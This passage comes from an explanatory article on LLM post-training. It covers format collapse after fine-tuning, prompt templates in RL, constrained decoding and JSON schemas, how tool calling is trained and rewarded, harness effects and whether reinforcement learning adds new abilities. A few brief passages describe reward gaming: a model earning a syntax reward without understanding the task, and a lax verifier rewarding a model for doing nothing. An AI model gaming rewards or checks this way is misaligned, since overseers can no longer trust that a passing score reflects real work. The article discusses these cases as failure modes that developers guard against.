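| Web questions | 9.7 | 0.1 | 11.1 |
| XSum (summarising news) | 6.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 |

The order of the two stages was essential. When Wang and colleagues trained the soft prompt and the model together, the model scored 0.8% on TriviaQA. Adding a worked example in ordinary language to every training input did no better.

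ProMoT also let some of the learning carry over to a related task. After standard fine-tuning on English-to-French translation, the model's English-to-German score fell from 8.8 to 0.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. Wang and colleagues count the output language as part of the format, and a model that kept writing French would score about that badly. With ProMoT, the German score rose from 8.8 to 15.6, but the summarising score still fell from 6.4 to 1.5.

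These results come from training a weak model on a single task. Current post-training mixes many tasks, which should make a total collapse into one format much less likely. Wang and colleagues saw some of this benefit with only two tasks. After standard fine-tuning on a mixture of RTE and French translation, the model still scored 15.8% on TriviaQA. Its German translation score was only 0.9, though, so the mixture did not protect every other format. Fine-tuning a finished model on one narrow task may still make it collapse into that task's format.

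The experiment also doesn't show whether the model from the standard run still had the trivia answers stored in its weights. ProMoT preserved the answers, but in a separate training run that ended with different weights. A clearer test is to keep the weights fixed and change only the format, as the gpt-oss user did.

### Training gains that are partly formatting

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, ran such a test on base models. They were examining reinforcement learning without SFT, as in DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Such work usually wraps each question in a template, and Liu and colleagues compared several ways of asking. The R1 template describes a conversation in which an assistant first reasons and then answers, with tags around each part. The Qwen template is the chat format of Alibaba's Qwen models. They also tried four worked examples, which is a traditional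 way to test a base model, and the bare question with nothing around it. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent:

| How the question was asked | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| Qwen template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Bare question | 33.1 | 38.2 |

The larger model therefore scored from 0% to 38% with the same weights. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba's pre-training data contained questions joined directly to their answers, so that a question on its own resembled the start of a training document. Alibaba did use question-and-answer data from chat models in pre-training, but Liu and colleagues are guessing at how the text was laid out.

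They then trained the smaller model with a modified version of GRPO under each template. With a suitable set of training questions, every version ended up at about 40%. The apparent gain from reinforcement learning therefore depended mostly on the starting point:

| Template | Before training | After training (approximate) | Apparent gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 7.9 | 40 | 32 |
| Qwen | 24.2 | 40 | 16 |
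| None | 33.1 | 40 | 7 |

About 25 of the 32 points that reinforcement learning adds in the first row only bring the model back to what it could already do when given the question without a template. A paper that reported only that row could claim that reinforcement learning had multiplied the score by five. Liu and colleagues conclude that the template destroyed an ability and reinforcement learning then rebuilt it. "Hid" might be a better word than "destroyed", since adding a template does not change the weights.

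The results from different training questions fit this reading. Under the Qwen template, training on GSM8K, a set of school word problems much easier than the test questions, gave the best result and nearly doubled the test score. Such easy problems are unlikely to have taught the model competition mathematics, but they may well have taught it to use what it already knew within the template. Under the R1 template, which suited the model worst, a narrow set of training questions gave a lower final score.

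The effect varies between base models. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered questions more often with the R1 template than without one. DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek made R1-Zero, was the least likely to answer a question without a template. A fair baseline therefore requires testing each model in several formats and reporting the best one. The problem may be becoming more common, because developers now include instructions and reasoning traces in mid-training, as Ai2 did with Olmo 3, and a base model may work best with whichever format that data used.

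Formatting still cannot explain every large gain. The larger Qwen model's scores on the traditional test and the bare question differed by 14 points. Olmo 3's score on competition mathematics rose by 52 points between the base and finished models, so a 14-point formatting effect would leave most of that rise unexplained.

### Constraining the output during generation

Developers often need output that a program can read, such as JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields. Training can make a model likely to write valid JSON but cannot guarantee that it will. The common fallback is to check the output and try again if it is invalid. According to a case study on the JSON Schema website, this is slow and expensive and may never succeed.

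Constrained decoding gives a guarantee by restricting the model's choice of tokens as it writes. Before each token, a program works out the set A of tokens that could legally come next. It sets the probability of all others to zero and scales up the rest:

p′(x) = p(x) / Σ p(y), summed over the tokens y in A

Here p(x) is the model's own probability for an allowed token x, and p′(x) is the probability after the constraint. The weights do not change, so the developer can switch the constraint off for the next request. Fine-tuning on JSON changes the weights and may affect requests that don't involve JSON.

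The constraint checks only the next token, so it can lead the model into text it would rarely have written. Suppose the format allows two opening words, and the model is equally likely to choose either. After the first, the model has a 1% chance of finishing with valid output, and after the second, a 99% chance. If the developer let the model write freely and kept only the valid results, 1% of them would start with the first word. Under the constraint, half of them do, and the program then has to force a continuation that the model gave very little probability.

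For this reason, the prompt should ask for the same format that the constraint enforces. Cohere, a company that sells access to language models, warns that unless a request for guaranteed JSON also includes an instruction to write JSON, the model may keep producing characters until it runs out of room. For example, it could keep adding whitespace, since JSON allows any amount between elements.

### Does a forced schema harm reasoning?

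Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that requiring models to follow a schema, which lists the fields the output must contain, makes them reason worse. They tested several models from 2024 on GSM8K, varying only how strictly the prompt described the output. One version asked for JSON without naming the fields, and another specified a schema with fields for the reasoning and the answer. The first three columns of figures show percentage scores averaged over several wordings of the prompt. The last shows the percentage of JSON replies that a parser could not read.

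| Model | Free text | JSON, no schema | JSON with schema | Unreadable JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 23.4 | 60.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1 | 64.7 | 48.9 | 22.8 |

Tam and colleagues argue that unreadable output was not the main cause of the losses. That holds for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which lost 25 points with almost no unreadable replies. It is doubtful for Claude 3 Haiku if its 60% rate of unreadable replies applies to the prompts with a schema, because those replies could then account for most of its 64-point loss. Failing to write JSON is a different problem from reasoning badly.

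They also found a simpler cause of the damage on another task, joining the last letters of several words. In JSON mode, a setting that AI companies offer for getting valid JSON, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer field before the reasoning field in every reply. A model writes from left to right, so an answer that comes first cannot use the reasoning that follows. The damage came from the order of the fields, and a schema that puts the reasoning first avoids it.

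On classification tasks, where the model only picks a label, JSON mode often matched or beat free text. Gemini 1.5 Flash was considerably better in JSON mode at choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases. Tam and colleagues suggest that the restriction helped by ruling out answers not on the list.

The makers of Outlines, a software library for constrained decoding, disputed the main finding, though they have a commercial interest in the question. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt showed that the free-text and JSON tests had used different prompts. One JSON prompt told Llama 3 8B that it "must use the tool", but didn't name a tool, describe the fields or mention JSON. Kurt reran three tasks with better prompts and found slightly higher scores with the constraint than without it: 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on joining letters, and 44% against 41% on tracking shuffled objects.

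These gains are too small to show that constraints help. The letter task had 150 questions, so a score near 75% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the 4-point difference is only six questions. The rerun is better evidence that this model's large losses in the original study came from the prompts, since the constrained version scored below 10% on the letter task in that study.

Kurt also rescored one set of the original free-text replies in three ways. A strict search for the requested wording scored 35% of them as correct, the language model that Tam and colleagues had used to extract answers scored 57%, and a more flexible search scored 61%. The replies were the same each time, so the 26-point spread came entirely from the scoring method.

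Part of the disagreement is about what JSON mode is. Tam and colleagues assumed that it works by constrained decoding, while Kurt describes it as a product of fine-tuning that guarantees nothing. OpenAI now calls JSON mode an older method and recommends supplying a full schema instead. Tam and colleagues tested that newer option on GPT-4o mini:

| Task | Free text | JSON mode | Enforced schema |
|---|---|---|---|
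| GSM8K | 94.6 | 87.0 | 91.7 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 82.9 | 76.4 | 81.8 |
| Joining last letters | 83.1 | 76.0 | 86.1 |

The enforced schema scored higher than JSON mode on all three tasks and higher than free text on one. Scores varied by several points depending on the prompt's wording, so the differences between free text and the enforced schema are hard to distinguish from noise. Together with Kurt's rerun, these results suggest that a well-designed schema lowers scores only slightly, and that most of the large drops came from poor prompts, badly ordered fields or unreadable output.

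A developer can also keep the reasoning out of the schema. Tam and colleagues had models answer in free text and then convert the answer to the required format, which gave almost the same scores as free text alone. Reasoning models similarly separate the two within a single reply. With gpt-oss, for example, a developer can leave the analysis channel unconstrained and apply the schema only to the final channel, after the model has worked out its answer.

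## How is a model trained to call tools?

A language model can only write text, so it cannot look up a hotel or run a program by itself. A tool call is text in an agreed format that the harness reads and carries out. Training has to teach the model to write tool calls when they would help, and to act sensibly on the results.

### One tool call from start to finish

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a successor to DeepSeek-R1, includes an example travel-planning task. The user wants a three-day trip starting from Hangzhou, with no hotel or restaurant repeated and a budget that depends on the price of the second night's hotel. The model has tools such as `get_all_hotels_by_city`, which takes a city name, and `submit_result`, which submits the finished plan.

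The harness starts by putting a description of each tool into the prompt, including its name, its purpose, and a schema that lists its arguments and their types. The model knows nothing else about an unfamiliar tool, so a fault in the description can look like a fault in the model. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2), describes one such bug. Its developers wrote tool descriptions in Markdown, which took 18.5% fewer tokens than JSON, but an early version omitted some fields of an airline-booking tool, so the model sometimes supplied `date_of_birth` where the tool required `dob`. Fixing the bug raised the score for single-turn requests on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether models write the right calls, from 74.65% to 76.98%.

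Whether a model calls a tool or answers normally depends only on whether its next tokens open a call or a reply. Sometimes it should make no call. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from a small model. When a user requested a cinema ticket, the model asked for the date and the name of the film instead of guessing them. When given a geometry question and a tool that could not help with it, the model answered directly.

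If the model calls a tool, it writes the tool's name and arguments (here, `get_all_hotels_by_city` with the city set to Hangzhou), then a token that ends the call. The harness stops generation, parses the text, runs the function and adds the result to the conversation as a new message. The model then continues from this longer text, either with another call or with its answer.

The only information carried over from earlier steps is what the harness leaves in the model's context. DeepSeek found that deleting the model's reasoning after each step made it work through the whole problem again before every call, so V3.2 keeps its reasoning until the user sends a new message. Some harnesses, including Roo Code and Terminus, return tool results as user messages, which triggers the deletion. DeepSeek recommends non-reasoning models for those harnesses.

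### Masking the returned result

A conversation with tool calls contains both the model's text and the tools' results, but training should change only how the model writes its own text. In SFT, the developer masks the user's prompt and the tool results, which excludes them from the loss but leaves them in the input. A list of hotels can be far longer than the call that fetched it, so without the mask the model would mostly learn to predict hotel names and prices. It might then invent a list instead of stopping to wait for the real one.

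In reinforcement learning, the mask also keeps the model from getting credit or blame for text it did not write. GRPO applies credit or blame to every token in an attempt, including the hotel list, so without the mask a failed plan would make the model treat an accurate list as less likely.

### Where the examples come from

Two projects from 2023 shaped early methods for training models to call tools. In Toolformer, Schick and colleagues had a language model insert possible tool calls into ordinary text, for example to a calculator, and kept the ones whose results made the following words easier to predict. In Gorilla, Patil and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the documentation of machine-learning software so that it could write calls to many different functions. Both mainly taught single calls, but a task such as planning a trip needs a long series of calls in which each result affects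 the next step.

Records of people doing such work with tools are scarce, so Moonshot generated its own for Kimi K2. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), it began by assembling tool descriptions. More than 3,000 came from real tools on GitHub that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to software. Moonshot generated over 20,000 more by dividing broad fields, such as financial trading or robot control, into specific applications and inventing tools for them.

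The pipeline then created thousands of agents, each with its own system prompt and selection of tools, and wrote tasks for them. Each task had a rubric that specified what counted as success, which patterns of tool use to expect, and what to check along the way. Language models played users with different personalities and talked to the agent over several turns. A simulator stood in for the tools. It tracked the effects of earlier calls, so that a booking made in one step still existed in the next, and added randomness so that calls could fail or only partly succeed.

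Finally, another language model graded each conversation against the rubric, and Moonshot kept only those that passed. This produced tens of thousands of examples for SFT. The simulator is the weak point, because a model can learn habits that work only with simulated tools. Moonshot acknowledged this and used real computing environments for programming tasks, where software tests could check the result.

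Later pipelines rely more on tools that actually run and on checks written in code:

| | Kimi K2 (July 2025) | DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | K2-Horizon (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Over 23,000 descriptions | Toolsets for 1,827 synthetic environments | 747,000 different definitions |
| Amount of data | Tens of thousands of conversations | 4,417 tasks in those environments | 13.8 million mid-training examples with tools |
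| What carries out the calls | A simulator, with real environments for code | Working functions on a stored database | Working functions in some pipelines, a simulator in others |
| Main check | A language model with a rubric | A program | Programs, with language models as reviewers |

The amounts are not directly comparable, since a model can attempt one task many times and K2-Horizon's total includes public datasets.

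For DeepSeek-V3.2, an agent filled a database with information from the internet, wrote tools for querying it, and then wrote a task, a solution and a program to verify the solution. The solution could reach the database only through the tools. The agent made each task harder step by step, and DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. In a sample of 50 tasks, an earlier version of the model solved 12% at the first attempt and GPT-5 solved 62%.

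One of K2-Horizon's pipelines identifies which tools produce information that other tools need, and builds tasks by following these links, so that every task has a workable series of calls. It also checks that the verifier rejects the database before the solution runs and accepts it afterwards. Without the check beforehand, a verifier that accepted everything could get through and reward a model for doing nothing.

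Some developers still use simulated tools. K2-Horizon's developers tested real MCP tools to find ones that worked, but used a language model to imitate them when generating conversations, because live servers limit requests and often fail. Other projects use real or working tools. *TOUCAN* (2025) offers 1.5 million examples made with real MCP environments, and *EnvFactory* (2026) uses a language model to write and test new environments. Moonshot has also released AgentENV, the software that ran the virtual computers for training Kimi K3, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*.

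Training at scale creates further problems. K2-Horizon's first mid-training runs produced a model that often called tools that did not exist. The developers traced this to their data, in which some conversations used undeclared tools or names that differed from the declared ones. In another conversation, an agent with a frozen terminal had repeated the same useless action 819 times, with new reasoning each time. The developers now reject any example that fails a long series of automatic checks.

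Pipelines differ in how they handle ordinary mistakes. EnvFactory removes failed calls from its SFT data. K2-Horizon keeps some failed calls, but only when the environment returned an error and the model then recovered. Keeping these recoveries seems better suited to long tasks, where a model will almost certainly make a mistake at some point, but neither report isolates the effect of doing so.

Examples generated this way are also limited by the ability of the model that produced them. K2-Horizon's developers tried to get past this limit by adding a second model, which could see the reference solution and the hidden tests and gave hints without revealing the answer. The first model solved 54.1% of about 169,000 tasks alone, and rerunning the failures with hints raised the total to 73.0%. Some of that gain would have come from a second attempt even without hints.

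### Three things to reward

Reinforcement learning lets the model try its own calls, but the developer has to decide what earns a reward. The main candidates are valid syntax, correct arguments and a finished task. Qian and colleagues combined the first two. A response earns 1 for having the required parts in the right order, plus

correctness = 6 × (points earned / points available) − 3

A model earns one point for choosing the right tools, one per call for the names of its arguments, and one for each correct value. If the right call looks up the weather in Hangzhou on 1 October, four points are available, one for the tool, one for the argument names, and two for the values (the city and the date). A model that gets only the date wrong earns three points, for a correctness reward of 1.5 instead of 3. An all-or-nothing reward would give it −3, the same as for an entirely wrong call.

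Qian and colleagues trained small models on 4,000 examples and tested them on BFCL. Part of that test compares each written call with an accepted answer. Other parts run the calls, continue over several turns, or offer only irrelevant tools to see whether the model refrains from calling them. The overall scores, in per cent, were:

| Model | Before training | SFT | Reinforcement learning, partial credit | Reinforcement learning, all or nothing |
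|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 19.4 | 40.7 | 46.2 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 33.0 | 42.0 | 53.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.0 | 36.5 | 58.4 | Not reported |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.1 | 44.2 | 44.1 | 36.0 |

Partial credit helped all three models tested with both rewards, though one improved by less than 2 points. The smallest Qwen model wrote correct calls about equally often under both rewards, but it refrained from irrelevant calls in 56% of cases with partial credit and only 12% with all-or-nothing scoring. For the Llama model, by contrast, all-or-nothing scoring mostly made the calls themselves less accurate. Reinforcement learning beat SFT on every Qwen model but only matched it on Llama, so its advantage may depend on what the model learned beforehand.

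A model can earn the syntax reward without understanding the task. When Qian and colleagues weighted syntax and correctness equally, the smallest model's score fell from 46.2% to 39.5%, and the two 3B models lost between 1 and 2 points.

Rewarding a model for correct arguments requires a known correct call at every step, and it penalises the model for finding another valid route. A common version of this method, which *SpaceTools* (2025) used as a baseline, splits a recorded conversation into single steps and checks whether the model reproduces each one, without running the tools. Qian and colleagues also split their conversations into steps. The model therefore always continues from a correct history and gets no practice at recovering from its own errors. This may be one reason even their best model solved only 18% of BFCL's multi-turn problems.

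When training rewards only the finished task, the model can take any route to completing it and learns from the real results of its calls. But success can be very rare. If a task takes 50 calls, each with a 95% chance of being right, and one mistake ruins the result, then only 0.95^50, or about 8%, of attempts succeed. When one bad call makes an attempt fail, training penalises the 49 good calls too.

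Failures outside the model can distort this reward further. Suppose three of four attempts succeed and the computer running the fourth crashes. If the crash counts as 0, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of −1.73 and trains the model to avoid what it did in that attempt. K2-Horizon's system discards the whole group when this happens. Discarding only the crashed attempt would bias the average, because long attempts with many calls crash more often.

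Developers have also tried penalising unnecessary calls or changing how strict the reward is during training (*MATCH*, 2026). Extra incentives can backfire. When Qian and colleagues rewarded longer reasoning, their smallest model's score fell by 13 points. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) studied models that can enlarge part of an image before answering. A bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used the tool led to more calls that fixed wrong answers, but also more calls that spoiled answers the model would have got right without the tool.

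### Unseen tools and changed names

To test whether a model learns to use new tools or only memorises those it trained on, DeepSeek trained an SFT checkpoint with reinforcement learning on its synthetic tasks alone. The model improved substantially on MCP-Mark, MCP-Universe and τ²-bench, benchmarks whose tools and environments it had not trained on. An earlier DeepSeek model, with reinforcement learning only on code and search, showed no such improvement, though this comparison is weaker because that model may have differed in other ways. Together, the results suggest that the variety of tools in training matters more than the number of tasks, since DeepSeek had only 4,417 of the varied synthetic tasks, compared with 24,667 coding tasks and 50,275 search tasks.

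Unlike BFCL, the τ-bench family has the model act as a customer service agent, which must talk to a simulated customer and follow a company's rules while changing records in a database. In τ²-bench, the customer can also operate some tools. A model that writes flawless calls can still fail by granting a refund that the rules forbid. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 63.8% on the airline tasks, 81.1% on retail and 96.2% on telecommunications. It also played the customer, so its scores depend partly on how helpful it was in that role. In November 2026, K2-Horizon's largest model beat two versions of GPT-5.6 on τ³-Banking, a newer test in the family. The same K2-Horizon model scored 65.3% on Toolathlon-Verified, which tests long tasks across many applications.

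Developers can change tool names during training to stop a model from relying on familiar ones. K2-Horizon's search and tool-use data randomise the names of tools and arguments, the order of the arguments, the descriptions and the way results appear. The chat template also varies, with three ways of presenting tools and three ways of writing calls. A model that sees the same task with many different tool names has to read the descriptions to succeed. Qian and colleagues took a quarter of their training examples from a dataset with randomised names for the same reason.

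They also report that their models learned to avoid irrelevant tool calls without being trained to do so. The 3B Qwen model avoided them in 85% of cases, up from 56%. But half of their examples came from ToolACE, a dataset they describe as teaching models when to call a tool and when to respond directly, so the training covered this behaviour more than they suggest.

### Unfamiliar harnesses

A harness sets the names of the tools, the instructions, the form of the results and the way to finish a task. K2-Horizon's developers randomised much of this, but their largest model still had trouble with unfamiliar harness formats, so they added a final round of SFT to correct it.

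Leading closed models seem to depend less on the harness. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compared harnesses while keeping the model the same. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, and in ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results. It ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step and carries out the best-rated one.

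METR then resampled the results many times to see how often each harness did better. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is close to chance. The specialised harness Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

Newer models have since replaced the two tested here, and the test used GPT-5 rather than the version OpenAI had trained specifically for Codex. Claude Code and Codex are also built for people who check in on the work, whereas METR's tasks run with no one present. GPT-5 often ended its runs in Codex by offering to do more, which would be useful in ordinary work with Codex, but here there was no user to respond.

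The open model DeepSeek-V3.2 scored between 72% and 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, in several harnesses. But on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, it scored 46.4% in Claude Code and 39.3% in Terminus. DeepSeek turned off reasoning for the Terminus run because of the problem with user messages, so the gap reflects both the loss of reasoning and the change of harness.

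Comparisons between models can hide such differences. In *Kimi K3*, Moonshot reports K3's result on DeepSWE, another software test, using its own Kimi Code harness, but takes most other models' results from the official leaderboard. On that leaderboard, K3 scored 67.3 with a different harness, mini-SWE-agent. The leaderboard score is fairer for comparing models, while the Kimi Code result is closer to what a customer using that product would get.

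### New capability or better access?

Several results suggest that tool training mostly helps a model use abilities it already has. DeepSeek first prompted its model to combine reasoning with tool use. The model did so occasionally, which was enough for reinforcement learning to build on. Qian and colleagues gave their models a search tool and 125 questions that each need several facts. The 7B Qwen model answered 69.6% correctly before training and 72.0% after, a gain of three questions. The 1.5B model rose from 20.8% to 44.0%, but it had averaged only 0.6 searches per question before training and made about twice as many afterwards. Much of its gain may therefore have come from using the tool at all.

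Other results are harder to explain as access alone. The 7B model's score on multi-turn problems rose from 4% to 18%, which is still low. DeepSeek's SFT checkpoint had already learned how to write calls, but practice with synthetic tools still improved its use of tools it had never seen. In the study of image tools, one model that was trained to answer the questions without the tool gained almost nothing from calling it, so it evidently needed practice with the tool itself.

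Scores with and without tools also suggest that using tools is partly a separate skill. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists these results, in per cent, for Humanity's Last Exam:

| Model | Without tools | With search | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 23.9 | 44.9 | 21.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.1 | 40.8 | 15.7 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 26.3 | 35.2 | 8.9 |

Without tools, the three models score within 3 points of each other, but with search their order reverses. Their unequal gains from search suggest that the benefit of a tool depends on more than what a model already knows. The search systems may also have differed, which could account for part of the gap.

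## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring out existing ones?

Training with tools seems to have helped models mostly by improving their use of abilities they already had. Researchers have tested whether the same is true of reasoning by giving a base model many attempts at each problem and checking whether it eventually matches its trained version. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test on mathematics, programming and questions about images in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they mostly used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which other researchers had already trained with RLVR.

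### Base models catch up with more attempts

The models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning problems, the 32B base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. The programming results followed the same pattern, and lucky guesses are unlikely to explain them because a wrong program almost never passes all its tests by chance.

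Coverage also shrank as training went on. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen:

| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 5% | 5% | 99.9% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model reliable on problem A, perhaps by reinforcing an approach that displaced the one needed for problem B. Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, where the base model also solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved.

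To rule out lucky guesses, the team read the reasoning behind the base model's rarest successes. The model had solved each of 25 GSM8K questions in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of those questions at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. The base model also assigned the trained model's solutions about the same probability as the likelier of its own, but the team checked this on only two competition problems, with 16 solutions from each model.

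With distillation, by contrast, a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model whether they were given few attempts or many. The teacher supplied solutions that the student might never have written, whereas reinforcement learning trained the model only on its own attempts.

### What pass@k can and cannot prove

If a base model solves a problem by valid reasoning within 128 attempts, the ability to solve it existed before reinforcement learning. Failure is weaker evidence that the ability is missing, because success may just be rare. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Yue and colleagues point out that even random typing would produce a correct solution with enough attempts, so any claim about what a base model cannot do needs a realistic limit on the number of attempts, k.

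Totals can also hide gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During RLVR, the model began to solve some of them but stopped solving a larger number of problems it had previously solved. A few of the new successes may have been due to chance. If the base model's success rate on a problem is one in 1,000, a second set of 256 attempts has a 23% chance of including a success even without training. Training only on the hardest problems, those with no success in eight attempts, raised pass@256 above the base model's, while training on easier ones could lower it.

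A crossover in the totals therefore proves a net loss of coverage, but it doesn't prove that the model gained nothing. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that RLVR without outside exploration mostly changes how often a model makes attempts it could already make, so it can use, keep or lose the correct solutions in the base model but cannot add any. This is convincing for a single problem, but a model uses the same weights for every problem, and practice on one could make the solution to another much more likely.

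### Gains from random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward is unrelated to the right answer. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and varied only what earned a reward. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, before this training.

| What earned the reward | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
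| The most common answer in 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Rewarding attempts by coin toss gives the model no information about which ones were right, so the improvement must have come from something already in the model. Shao and colleagues identified one candidate, the model's habit of writing Python code in its reasoning without running it. Before training, 65% of the answers used code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the answers without code. After training, more than 90% used code.

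That habit explains only part of the gain. If every answer had used code and accuracy with code had stayed the same, the score would have risen 11.5 points to 60.9%. Better formatting is a plausible explanation for the other 10 points because this model is very sensitive to its prompt.

Random rewards should cancel out on average, since they push each attempt up as often as down. In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the drift to GRPO's cap on how far one update can change a token's probability. With a cap of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.1 stops gaining at 0.12, but a token with a probability of 0.9 never reaches its limit of 1.08, because probabilities can't exceed 1. The cap therefore holds back unlikely tokens more than likely ones, so random updates strengthen whatever the model already tends to write.

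Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on unreliable rewards, lists two alternatives. One is contamination, where the model saw the test problems during pre-training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The other alternative is that stronger models benefit more, whatever family they belong to. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that random rewards can help without contamination. They also found that the cap makes a model's output less varied, but that this is not enough to improve the model.

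On AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the models' training data, rewards not based on the correct answer changed the Qwen model's score by only −0.4 to 4.5 points. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers also did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse, while rewards for correct answers helped. The information in the reward therefore mattered for those models, but it may only have helped them choose among approaches they already had.

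Later work has used the effect to test what a model already contains. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 checkpoint with coin-toss rewards on questions made of random tokens. The outcome differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the random tokens. The reward was uninformative in both cases, so the instruction must have drawn out behaviour that training then reinforced.

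A large benchmark gain on a Qwen model, even within a single family of tests, is weak evidence of a new ability.

### Composing known skills

ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA project, is a leading example of the opposite view. *CoScale-RL* (2026) cites its claim that prolonged reinforcement learning can by itself extend what a model can do. According to Zhang and colleagues, ProRL's gains included synthetic reasoning tasks on which base models were weak. Yue and colleagues found that the base model still overtook the trained one when they raised the number of attempts per training problem from 8 to 32, but they did not rule out ProRL's claim and left the effect of much larger training runs as an open question.

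Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, designed a task that pre-training could not have covered. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of text and gave them meaningless names such as `func_16`. Llama 3.1 8B first learned each function through SFT on its own correct solutions. They gave the model the function definitions when it wrote those solutions but removed them before training, so the model had to memorise what each function did.

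Reinforcement learning then gave the model problems that combined two functions, with a reward only for the correct final string. For example, one function turns "tihess" into "tihes" by removing repeated neighbouring letters, and another reverses that to give "sehit". The test problems combined functions that the model knew from SFT but had not met during reinforcement learning. The scores are percentages:

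| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25 | Near 0 |
| SFT on correct solutions with two functions | 15 | At most 2.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on two functions | 64 | 27 |

What the model learned from two-function problems carried over to longer chains, raising its score on four-function problems from 1% to about 15%. On five-function problems, a version trained on both one- and two-function problems led the starting model by 4 points when each had one attempt per problem, and by about 25 points when each had 1,024. On problems with one or two functions, the lead shrank as the number of attempts grew.

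Yuan and colleagues conclude that earlier studies found no new abilities because they tested problems that base models could already solve with enough attempts. This choice of problems explains the lack of gains better than it explains the loss of coverage that Yue and colleagues saw.

The first stage, SFT, may also have made the effect look larger. It used about 116,000 examples, each with a single function, and afterwards the model ignored how the functions were combined in more than half of its responses to three-function problems. After training on two-function problems, this error disappeared, and most of the remaining failures were mistakes in applying a single function. Llama 3.1 8B had probably already seen plenty of code with nested functions, so reinforcement learning may partly have undone a habit learned in SFT.

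One result is harder to explain this way. The same practice with strings raised the score on three-number problems in Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, from 17% to 35%. It helped only a model that had already learned Countdown's basic operations. A separate study of Countdown, *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), found that what models learned through reinforcement learning carried over to problems with more numbers and to new shapes of expression, although some deeply nested shapes remained difficult.

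Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, looked at whether reinforcement learning could also invent a strategy. They gave Qwen2.5 1.5B arithmetic problems with symbols in place of numbers. Half the problems asked for the result of a series of steps, which is easiest to find by working forwards. The other half gave the result and asked for the starting number, which is easiest to find by working backwards. SFT taught the model one strategy or both on problems with 2 to 5 steps, and reinforcement learning then used problems with 6 to 9. The approximate scores, in per cent, were:

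| Strategies in the SFT examples | After SFT, 2–5 steps | After reinforcement learning, 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 80 | 60 |
| Backwards only | 80 | 50 |
| Both | 80 | At least 95 |

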